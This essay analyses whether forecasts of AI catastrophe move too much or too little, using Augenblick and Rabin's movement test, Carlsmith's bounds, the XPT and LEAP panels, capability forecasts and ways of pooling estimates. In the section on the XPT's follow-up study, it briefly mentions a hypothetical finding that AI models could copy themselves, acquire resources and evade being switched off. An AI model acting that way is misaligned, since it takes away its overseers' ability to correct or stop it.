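A ratio can also be near 1 because opposite mistakes cancel out. On Betfair, prices overreacted early in games and underreacted later. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found both errors in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets, with people overreacting to weak evidence and underreacting to strong evidence. Most individual news items are weak evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. If the finding carries over, people will revise their forecasts too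 much from week to week and too little when something decisive happens.

### Could it all be noise?

Random reporting errors can look like overreaction in this test too, because each error moves the estimate away from the true belief and the next report tends to move it back. Errors with variance σ² add 2σ² to the expected excess at each revision. To explain the volunteers' 20%, the errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points when the true belief is 50%. Someone who believed 50% would then report below 37% or above 63% about a third of the time, which Augenblick and Rabin find implausible. Rounding usually has little effect. In their main simulation, rounding to the nearest 5% gives a ratio of 1.001 and rounding to the nearest 10% gives 1.094. In other simulations, rounding can raise or lower the ratio.

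Typing mistakes are an implausible explanation for errors that large. Changes of mood or attention are more plausible, and Augenblick and Rabin would also count those as failures of rationality. The 20% figure shows that people's estimates move too much, but not whether the cause is noise or overreaction to news.

### Starting from 2%

For a forecaster who starts at 2%, expected movement over the life of the question is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. A climb to 10% and back produces a movement of 2 × 0.08² = 0.0128, about two thirds of that. That alone doesn't show the forecaster moved too much, because 0.0196 is an average over possible futures, including those in which the catastrophe happens. A jump from 2% to 100% has a movement of 0.96. If a catastrophe would come without warning, the 2% of futures that contain one account for 98% of the expected movement.

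In a 2023 essay on AI risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains a limit that is more useful for judging one person. Rational forecasters should never think there is more than a 1/x chance that their own estimate will grow x-fold. If someone at 2% expected a 30% chance of reaching 10%, their expected future estimate would be at least 3%, so their present estimate should already be at least 3%. Since 10% is five times 2%, the chance they give to reaching it should be at most one in five.

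By the same reasoning, applied to the probability of no catastrophe, someone at 10% has at most a 92% chance (0.90/0.98) of ever returning to 2%. The chance of the whole swing, from 2% to 10% and back, is at most 18%. The chance of two such swings is at most 3.4%, and of three at most 0.6%. One swing is therefore unremarkable, but three are hard to reconcile with rational updating, whatever evidence the person saw. This assumes that we didn't pick the person from a large group for being jumpy.

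Small slips matter more at this end of the scale. Slips with a standard deviation of one percentage point add 0.0002 to expected excess movement with each revision. Someone who revises monthly would accumulate 0.0196 of excess movement in a little over eight years, equal to a rational forecaster's total expected movement.

A bigger difficulty is that the question hasn't resolved. Suppose a forecaster rises from 2% to 10% on excellent evidence. Movement is only 0.0064, but uncertainty has gone up from 0.0196 to 0.09, so this fully justified rise scores as excess movement of 0.0064 + 0.0704 = 0.0768. If the evidence had a 20% chance of raising the estimate to 10% and an 80% chance of lowering it to zero, the fall would have scored −0.0192. The two cases average to zero, since 0.2 × 0.0768 = 0.8 × 0.0192, but only one of them happens. When an estimate moves from p to q, the excess is (2p − 1)(p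 − q), which is close to q − p when p is small. Until the outcome is known, the test therefore mostly measures whether the estimate went up.

A larger panel doesn't help much. If a hundred people rise from 2% to 10% after the same discovery, each scores 0.0768. Treating them as a hundred independent cases would make the evidence of excess movement look overwhelming, even though they may all have seen the same one-in-five outcome.

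Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their test only when total movement across the data is at least 3. To reach that total, we would need about 153 questions that start at 2%, all with independent outcomes and followed until those outcomes are known, but AI catastrophe gives us only one.

### Can a rational forecast drift in one direction?

Forecasts of unlikely events often fall a little every month. Carlsmith explains why such a trend doesn't mean that the forecasters should have lowered their estimates sooner, as people who notice it tend to think. Suppose you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open a newspaper that will tell you. There is a 99% chance that your estimate will rise by one point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points. The expected change is zero, as the martingale property requires, even though your estimate will almost certainly rise.

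This can happen whenever the possible changes are skewed, with a likely small change one way and an unlikely large change the other way. Questions of the form "will X happen by year Y?" usually have this property. Suppose that at the end of 2026, a forecaster estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2050, believing that the chance of one is a constant 1% each year.

| End of year | Estimate if nothing has happened |
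|---|---|
| 2026 | 21.4% |
| 2027 | 20.6% |
| 2036 | 13.1% |
| 2046 | 3.9% |
| 2050 | 0% |

In the first year, the estimate has a 99% chance of falling to 20.6% and a 1% chance of jumping to 100%. The average is still 21.4%, so the forecaster has no reason to lower the estimate in advance. There is a 79% chance that the forecaster will revise down every year until 2050.

The movement test gives the right answer here only if we include the futures in which the catastrophe happens. If nothing happens, total movement is 0.002 and uncertainty falls by 0.168, so the forecaster seems to have moved about 1% as much as a rational person should. If the catastrophe happens, movement averages about 0.78. Averaged over all futures, movement equals the fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin make a similar point with a politician who loses an election at the first gaffe, and conclude that a single series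 of forecasts can rarely show that someone moved too little.

A forecast can therefore stay the same even though the forecaster's view of the risk has changed. If the forecaster in the table still says 21.4% at the end of 2031, when 19 years remain instead of 24, the implied yearly chance of catastrophe has risen from 1% to 1.26%. A panel whose median for a fixed date hasn't changed in five years may have become considerably more worried about each remaining year.

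The hazard from AI is unlikely to be constant, however, and some people should expect their worry to rise before it falls. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace in which you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. After a mile, you will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. You should be 80% confident that you will see no sign and raise your estimate to 10%, even though you still think you will probably survive.

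Carlsmith's earlier forecast had the same structure. He gave a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would be developed by 2070, and a 5% chance that they would cause an existential catastrophe by then. If the systems arrive and nothing else changes, the 5% should rise to 5%/0.65, or about 8%. This three-point rise was likely from the start and would not have been an overreaction, but a rise to 30% would have needed further evidence. Carlsmith later decided that 5% had been too low, because he expected to put the risk much higher than 8% once such systems existed.

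That admission raises a problem for anyone who wants to correct jumpy forecasts. Carlsmith, writing when GPT-4 was new, imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be frighteningly capable. This person puts the chance of doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. When GPT-6 arrives and is as capable as expected, the person jumps to 50%, which is inconsistent with the earlier 20%. Someone who would say 50% in that situation should have been at 42% before GPT-6 arrived (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10).

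The jump counts as excess movement, but the test doesn't show which estimate was wrong. If the person panicked, we should move the new estimate back towards the old one. If they had earlier failed to imagine something foreseeable, we should use the new estimate alone. Carlsmith generally trusts the later self, who has seen more, but allows for exceptions. For example, people who are afraid of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash today just because they know they will be terrified on board.

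Counting revisions doesn't show whether a forecaster changes their mind too much either. Thomas Kwa, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, calculates that an estimate starting at 50% and moving one point at a time takes 2,500 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%, because 0.25/0.01² = 2,500. Over ten years, that is four or five changes a week. The same formula gives an average of 196 steps for an estimate that starts at 2%.

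A reply to Kwa describes a forecaster who also starts at 50% but thinks the danger is spread evenly over the next ten years and will come without warning. This forecaster moves by only about a tenth of a point in a typical week. Both forecasters are rational and differ only in how they expect the evidence to arrive. The average number of steps is also misleading about the typical case at low probabilities. Forecasters who start at 1% take 99 steps on average, but half of them reach zero on the first step.

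### Does the crowd move too much as well?

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, which it combines into a running aggregate called the community prediction. In *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions*, Grilo (2023) measured how far these aggregates moved during the second half of each question's life.

| | All questions | Artificial intelligence category |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 5,335 | 199 |
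| Of which resolved | 2,337 | 50 |
| Mean movement | 0.0238 | 0.0219 |
| Mean uncertainty reduction | 0.0191 | 0.0144 |
| Ratio of the two means | 1.25 | 1.52 |

The crowd's forecasts seem to move too much, especially on AI, but several features of the data make the ratios hard to interpret. More than half of the questions were still open and so had no outcome to include, and leaving out the outcome can change the ratio a lot. When Augenblick and Rabin left it out for their individual forecasters, the ratio rose from 1.20 to 1.32.

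Grilo also included questions about quantities, such as dates, by rescaling the answers to run from 0 to 1. For a quantity, p(1 − p) is only an upper limit on the uncertainty, so the test doesn't apply in the same form. A community prediction can also change because different people are forecasting, even if no one has changed their mind.

Grilo concludes that the predictions are compatible with rational updating, because the p-values averaged 0.425 for all questions and 0.413 for AI. This is weak evidence, because each p-value comes from a test of a single question, which even an irrational forecaster will often pass. Pooling independent questions would have given a much better chance of detecting a small, consistent tendency to update too much.

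Community predictions with more excess movement also tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of 0.26 between excess movement and the Brier score. The revisions didn't necessarily make the forecasts worse, because a surprising event leads to a large revision and also gives the earlier forecasts a bad score.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, show both kinds of error. In *financial prediction markets*, Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied contracts on whether a company's earnings will beat analysts' consensus forecast. The prices' implied expectations were more accurate than the analysts' forecasts but overreacted in the short term, while the analysts underreacted. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a price jump one day typically reversed the next, according to research described by DL News, a cryptocurrency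 news site.

Over longer periods, political prices seem to move too little. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examined 429,000 yes-or-no contracts on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, and found that prices in political markets stay too close to 50%. An event priced at 80% happens more than 80% of the time, so its price should have been higher. The two findings are compatible, since a price can move too much from day to day while staying too close to 50% overall.

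No published study seems to have run the movement test on both individual forecasts and their average for the same yes-or-no questions. Suitable data exist. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) models both individual forecasts and the crowd's belief for 166 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2013, but it aims to produce accurate probabilities.

Such a study could show where the volunteers' 20% comes from. If it is all independent noise, averaging 25 people would cut the excess per revision from 0.0137 to about 0.0005. If people overreact to the same news in the same way, their average will keep the whole excess. If they hold different pieces of evidence, as in the private-signal example for inflation, the average will stay too close to its starting point. When that point is well below 50%, as it is for AI catastrophe, the average will tend to be too high if the group's combined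 evidence is reassuring and too low if it is alarming.

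## Do forecasts of AI catastrophe show this pattern?

A full test would need the same people's estimates of AI catastrophe on at least two dates, followed by the outcome. The outcome is not yet known, and repeated estimates are scarce. Most of the evidence comes from two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) took place in 2022, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public since summer 2025.

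### Four months of argument

The XPT had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate or long-run risk in general. They worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons in teams, and the two groups exchanged arguments only in the later stages. The organisers gave prizes for good written reasons. Nobody could score forecasts for dates after 2030 in time, so on those questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers.

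Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these medians for the 88 superforecasters and roughly 30 AI experts who answered:

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
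| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The groups disagree most, in relative terms, about the near future. The probability that experts assign to a catastrophe is 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but less than 6 times for 2100. In their written reasons, the forecasters mainly discussed whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have any workable way to kill so many people.

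Four months of argument did little to change participants' views. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they are unlikely to face embarrassing feedback on their accuracy.

That would be a form of underreaction, but the tournament results don't establish it. A superforecaster at 2% who learns that AI experts are at 12% has good reason to move only if the experts' arguments are new and their judgment seems sound. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger to humanity. A sceptic could therefore attribute the experts' worry to which experts chose to take part. Participants also had to spread their attention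 over 59 questions, and some later said they were putting in less effort by the time the two groups met.

In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the institute tried again with 22 people and a single topic. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it and came to understand one another's arguments well. Yet the worried group's forecast fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, which closed about 8% of the gap between them on the log-odds scale.

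The sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body concluded that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. But they gave such a finding only about a 1% chance by 2030. Someone with those beliefs should expect their estimate to stay almost unchanged for years and, in rare cases, to jump tenfold. A flat series of estimates from such a person is therefore very weak evidence about whether they react correctly to new information.

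### The 2026 panel

LEAP asked its panel about AI catastrophe in its ninth wave, between May 19 and June 10, 2026. Panelists answered for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert, AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
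| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The Forecasting Research Institute computed the share of each person's forecast of total catastrophic risk that came from AI. For the median expert, the share was about two thirds in the rapid-progress scenario and 30% in the slow one.

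*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts, when not asked to assume any scenario, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The XPT's AI experts had put it at 0.35% and 5%. Read as one series, these figures suggest that experts' estimates for 2050 fell by more than half during four years of very fast progress in AI.

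The XPT and LEAP forecasts come from different groups of people, so they don't form one series. The XPT's experts had volunteered for a long tournament about threats to humanity, and about half of them dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. LEAP's experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The whole difference between 5% and 2% could be due to who answered.

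### The people who answered twice

LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, comes closest to the data that economists use. For the first time, the institute repeated a question from the first wave, nine months earlier. The question was how important AI would be overall in 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels, so an expected level can be calculated for each person.

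The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. Between the two answers, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than one level, 11% (about 29) fell by more than one level, and 74% stayed within one level. But the experts' mean rose by only 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06.

This looks like the invented panel of five whose members changed their forecasts while their mean stayed the same. It has at least three possible explanations, and each requires a different correction to the mean.

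Suppose first that panelists learned different things. A programmer may have watched AI take over most of a job, while an economist studying hospitals saw one pilot project after another fail. Each changed their forecast by the right amount given what they knew, but the mean moved too little, as in the private-signal example for inflation.

Now suppose that everyone's considered view rose by the same 0.2 of a level, and that each answer included a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6 of a level. Then about 17% of people would rise by more than a level and 8% would fall by more than a level, which is fairly close to what happened. The mean would have moved by the right amount, but most of the large individual changes would be due to random error.

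The third possibility is that people reacted to real news but changed their forecasts by 50% more than it justified. If the justified changes averaged 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.57, the reported changes would average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.85, and the shares of big movers would again be about 17% and 8%. If the upward drift came from news that everyone saw, the mean moved too far.

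A rough calculation suggests that the individuals moved too much, through noise or overreaction. For forecasts of a quantity, the equivalent of the movement test is that a rational person's squared revision equals, on average, the fall in the variance of their forecast. Since 26% of people moved by more than one level, the mean squared revision was at least 0.26, even if we count everyone else as not moving.

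We can compare that with how uncertain the panelists were. In the eighth wave, experts on average gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. With a mean of about 8.06, their combined distribution had a variance of at least 1.2. Some of this variance is disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement and people's own uncertainty each account for roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts across the panel's questions. If the same holds here, a typical expert's own variance was about 0.6 after the revision, so it should have been at least 0.86 beforehand.

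If the experts updated rationally, then nine months removed about 30% of their uncertainty about a date fifteen years away, or over half if the revisions followed a bell curve. That is a lot to have learned about 2040, even though AI changed a great deal in those months. The institute could run the test properly, because it has each panelist's full distribution from both waves. A third round of answers would also help. If slips explain the large changes, people should on average move about halfway back, whereas changes based on sound evidence shouldn't reverse.

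The superforecasters' mean rose by 0.39, about twice as much as the experts', and the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. They converged more in nine months of reading the news than the XPT's two sides did in four months of debate. But the levels measure AI's importance rather than its danger, so a person can move from level 8 to level 9 without becoming more worried about catastrophe. In the same wave, 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive.

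### Forecasts of capabilities have been too slow

Forecasts of AI capabilities have an advantage over the importance scale because many of them can already be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

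| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
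| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than those of most other LEAP panelists, so the panel's typical error was larger than Todd's. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

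A forecast that turns out too low shows underreaction only if the forecaster had raised it and it still fell short. One such case is forecasts of the task horizon published by METR, a group that tests AI systems. The task horizon is the time a human expert needs for the longest software tasks that an AI can complete 80% of the time. When the eighth wave opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Panelists knew this, and by then AI progress had already exceeded several of the XPT's forecasts. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

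The pattern fits an average that repeatedly moves in the right direction, but not far enough. The evidence is weaker than the number of questions suggests, because the benchmark scores, the task horizon and the revenue all depend on one surprise, that AI progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast. Todd also scored many of the forecasts before their deadlines. In October 2026, a forecast for December can be shown to be too low, but rarely too high, so early scoring favours the conclusion that people were too slow.

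Todd's account of his own errors shows how a reasonable person could have made them. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last or return to the older one, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the two. Someone who thinks both outcomes equally likely should forecast a value in the middle, which will be wrong whichever happens, so this kind of error isn't a failure to react to new evidence.

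Todd also admits to a real mistake. He had not appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. On the log-odds scale, these steps are 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12%, also two percentage points, is only 0.20. People who project scores forward in percentage points will therefore underestimate progress while the score is low. Todd corrected this by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

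Forecasters' underestimates of AI capabilities don't show that their estimates of catastrophe are too low as well. Many of the same people made both kinds of forecast, and the superforecasters, who expected the slowest progress in capabilities, are also the least worried. But for capable AI to cause a catastrophe, someone has to lose control of it or misuse it, and other people's defences have to fail. We also have little evidence so far that skill at one kind of question carries over to the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* report found that short-run accuracy in the XPT was almost unrelated to views on long-run risk.

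Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, although it advanced much faster than they thought it would. A given level of capability has so far changed the world less than they assumed. This is only weakly reassuring about catastrophe, since a dangerous system could do its damage before it affected economic statistics, but it doesn't support raising the estimates.

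### How much should faster progress raise the risk?

The two scenarios in LEAP's ninth wave provide a yardstick. If the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2% in a slow world and 10% in a rapid one, and q is the probability of the rapid world, then

total risk = 10% × q + 2% × (1 − q).

Suppose a forecaster gives the rapid world a 20% chance. Total risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. After a year of surprising progress, the forecaster raises that chance to 60%, and total risk becomes 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%.

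Raising the probability of the rapid world from 20% to 60% multiplies its odds by six, which takes strong evidence. The same evidence only roughly doubles the odds of catastrophe. News about AI progress is much weaker evidence about catastrophe than about progress, because most rapid worlds in this example still avoid catastrophe.

Under this yardstick, even a forecaster who becomes certain of the rapid world can't go above 10% without changing their view of how dangerous that world is. If someone goes from 3.6% to 20% while raising the chance of the rapid world to 60%, they must also have raised the risk within it from 10% to 32%. Evidence that safety methods are failing, or that companies are abandoning precautions, could justify that change, but a new benchmark record can't by itself.

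Changes in the two parts can also offset each other. If the chance of the rapid world again rises to 60%, but good results in safety research halve the risk within it to 5%, total risk is 3.8%, close to the 3.6% at the start. An average forecast that barely moves may therefore come from people who have changed their estimates of both parts.

This illustration leaves out the worlds in between. If the 40 points of probability had come from a middle world with a risk of, say, 5%, rather than from the slow world, total risk would have risen by 2 points instead of 3.2. The 2% and the 10% are also medians over many people, and medians don't necessarily combine the way one person's probabilities do.

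The starting value of 20% is at least realistic. Without a scenario, the experts' estimate is 2% by 2050. That is a quarter of the way from their 1% for slow progress to their 5% for rapid progress, which would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress. The figures for 2030 imply 24%. In 2025, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute had reported this as a probability, but corrected the wording after critics pointed out that it is a forecast of other people's opinions (comments on *Introducing LEAP*, 2025).

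The XPT's closing survey allows a similar sum for extinction. Its median superforecaster gave a 13% chance that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The medians for extinction by 2100 were 1% if it did and 0.225% overall, which leaves about 0.11% if it did not. In LEAP's eighth wave, the median superforecaster gave such AI, under a somewhat different definition, an 80% chance of existing by 2100, with 2047 as the middle year if it does. That comes to about 40% by 2047. Putting 40% in place of 13% raises the risk of extinction to 0.47%, again about double. (The 1% covers extinction from any cause, so the true effect could be smaller.)

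Some people have even less reason to revise their forecasts when progress is faster. Both of the groups that Rosenberg and colleagues brought together already expected AI to exceed human performance in almost all economically relevant work by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. They disagree about what happens afterwards and how soon, so news that AI is arriving early mainly changes when they expect things to happen.

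### Does the finding from economics carry over?

Since nobody can run the economists' regression on AI catastrophe, the case for carrying their finding over rests on whether the same conditions hold.

#### Shared and private evidence

Economic forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, but much of the evidence about AI is public. Everyone on a panel can read about the same model releases. In LEAP's ninth wave, those who expected early government restrictions cited the same event, Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. When forecasters overreact to the same news, averaging their forecasts does not reduce the overreaction.

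Forecasters may also share a starting point. The XPT gave participants background material on AI risk that included seven earlier estimates or survey results, four of which were exactly 5%. If seeing that figure moved participants' answers towards it, averaging more answers wouldn't remove the effect.

People inside AI companies still have some private evidence. They see models before release and know how carefully their employers test them, and a panel's average will probably move too little in response to what only they know. The comparison with inflation surveys therefore works better the more a question depends on what happens inside these companies. It works less well for whether a tenth of humanity will die by 2100, because that depends much more on how governments and societies respond, and few panelists have evidence about those responses that the others lack.

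#### Different starting beliefs

In the model that explains the economic surveys, everyone starts from the same forecast and then sees different signals, but forecasters of AI risk seem to start far apart. Participants in the XPT who gave high estimates for one kind of risk tended to give high estimates for others, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this may reflect general beliefs about how fragile the world is. In the later study, even the most informative question resolving by 2030 would, in expectation, narrow the 25-percentage-point gap between the two groups by only about one point.

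If people disagree because their outlooks differ, averaging their forecasts leaves out less of the evidence that only some of them have. This weakens the main reason to expect the average to underreact, and so the reason to push it further from its starting point.

Different starting beliefs can also make an average seem to update too little, even when every forecaster updates correctly. For example, if one forecaster starts at 20% and another at 0.12%, and both see the same evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, correct updating takes them to 42.9% and 0.36%. Their mean rises from 10.1% to 21.6%, which multiplies its odds by about 2.5, although each forecaster's odds tripled.

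If Karger and colleagues are right that people search for confirmation, individual forecasters would update too little, and their average would move too little as well. But people who discount evidence against their view may also overreact to evidence that supports it. A worrying test result would then raise the worried group's estimates too far and barely change the sceptics', so the average could move too much or too little, depending on how many of each the panel contains.

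#### The format of the answer

Inflation forecasters answer in a familiar unit, but people forecasting extinction may give very different numbers depending on how the question is asked. When the XPT's organisers surveyed the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% among people who answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, among people who answered in the form "1 in X".

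The two versions also gave respondents different example probabilities for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from the format alone. Superforecasters are used to small probabilities, and many experts had settled views before they saw the question, so both groups should be less easily swayed, though how much less is unknown. An effect a thousand times smaller would still multiply their estimates by several hundred.

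The format matters less when the same people answer the same question twice, because a constant distortion in log-odds cancels out of the revision, but rounding doesn't cancel. Suppose everyone on a panel believes the probability is 1.1%, evidence raises this to 1.4%, and they all answer in whole percentages. They report 1% both times, so the average doesn't change. Once their beliefs pass 1.5%, they report 2% and the reported average doubles. Rounding should therefore make the average underreact to small pieces of news and then jump.

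Some superforecasters in the XPT answered zero for extinction by 2030, which is even worse, because no evidence could raise a probability of exactly zero.

#### Horizon and feedback

Their long horizon is the strongest reason to expect forecasts of AI catastrophe to overreact on average. Halperin and Mazlish found average overreaction in forecasts made two or more years ahead. Questions about 2050 and 2100 lie far beyond even their ten-year forecasts, and forecasters will get no feedback on them for decades.

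The XPT gives this some support. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most convinced of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. These findings concern the level of the forecasts, not the revisions, so they aren't strictly evidence of overreaction. But we would expect them if feedback keeps people moderate.

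An upward correction for underreaction, borrowed from one-year inflation forecasts, would therefore be hard to justify for forecasts about 2100. It is easier to justify for forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, because the horizon is similar and average forecasts have been too slow to change.

#### Missing outcomes

The lack of outcomes makes both errors hard to detect but doesn't favour either. More frequent forecasts would only partly help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has frontier AI models forecast AI catastrophe and other risks every week, with each model doing its own web research. Within a year this will produce a longer series than any human panel has. That series can show how much the models' estimates jump about, but the models draw on much the same public sources, so they may overreact together.

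In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He adds that researchers still need to learn how quickly that success fades on less traditional ones.

#### Opposite errors in one estimate

The conditions point in different directions, and each may apply to only part of a forecast. Short horizons and private knowledge inside the laboratories suggest that a panel will update too slowly on how fast AI is advancing. Long horizons, shared news and the lack of feedback suggest that it will overreact when judging how dangerous advanced AI would be.

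In a hypothetical case, the evidence justifies raising the chance of the rapid world from 20% to 60%, and the risk within that world from 10% to 15%, so total risk should rise from 3.6% to 9.8%. The panel raises the chance of the rapid world only to 40%, but doubles the risk within it to 20%. Its total is 9.2%, which is close to the right answer even though both parts are badly wrong. Extremizing the total to correct for underreaction, or shrinking it to correct for overreaction, would change a number that was nearly right.

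## Which average should be used when estimates differ a hundredfold?

A panel's estimates have to be averaged into one forecast before that forecast can be corrected. Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ by factors of a hundred or more, so the choice of average can matter more than the correction.

Suppose five people put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is 12.6%. The median, or middle answer, is 2%. A trimmed mean drops the same number of answers from each end and averages the rest. Without the 0.1% and the 50%, it is 4.3%.

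The geometric mean of odds multiplies everyone's odds together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of forecasters:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The product of the panel's five odds is 2.3 × 10⁻⁸. Its fifth root gives odds of 0.0297, or a probability of 2.9%. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, this method is the same as averaging the log-odds and converting back.

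### Whose change of mind shows up?

Each of the last three rows makes one change to the original panel.

| Panel | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.6% | 4.3% | 2% | 2.9% |
| Highest falls from 50% to 25% | 7.6% | 4.3% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.01% | 12.6% | 4.3% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Middle rises from 2% to 4% | 13.0% | 5.0% | 4% | 3.3% |

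The mean depends mostly on the highest forecaster, whose estimate accounts for 50 of the 63.1 percentage points in the sum of the five estimates. If that person halves their estimate, the mean falls by five points, even if the other four don't change theirs. If the lowest forecaster cuts their estimate to a tenth, the mean falls by less than 0.02 points.

The geometric mean responds to proportional changes. If one of five people multiplies their odds by k, the pooled odds change by a factor of k^(1/5), whatever that person's starting odds. The tenfold drop in the lowest forecast therefore matters more than the halving of the highest. So jumpy forecasters move the arithmetic mean most when they are very worried, and the geometric mean most when they give tiny probabilities.

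The median ignores both of those changes, but it doubles when the middle forecaster's estimate doubles. It can jump much further in a polarized panel. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the typical sceptic ended at 0.12% and the typical worried participant at 20%. A panel of three such sceptics and two such worriers has a median of 0.12%. If one sceptic adopts the worriers' estimate, the median becomes 20%, while the geometric mean of odds rises only from 1.0% to 2.9% and the arithmetic mean from 8.1% to 12.0%.

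### If one forecaster is right and the rest are wrong

The arithmetic mean is correct when the forecasts come from rival accounts of the world, one of which is true. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a question about "Cambridge" that could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, and the probability of a yes is 30% on one and 80% on the other, the overall probability is their mean, 55%.

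Now suppose that each of our five panelists has a different theory of how advanced AI will behave, that exactly one theory is right, and that we have no idea which. The probability of catastrophe is then 12.6%. The most worried panelist's theory contributes 10 percentage points, so the total can't fall below 10% however low the other four estimates are.

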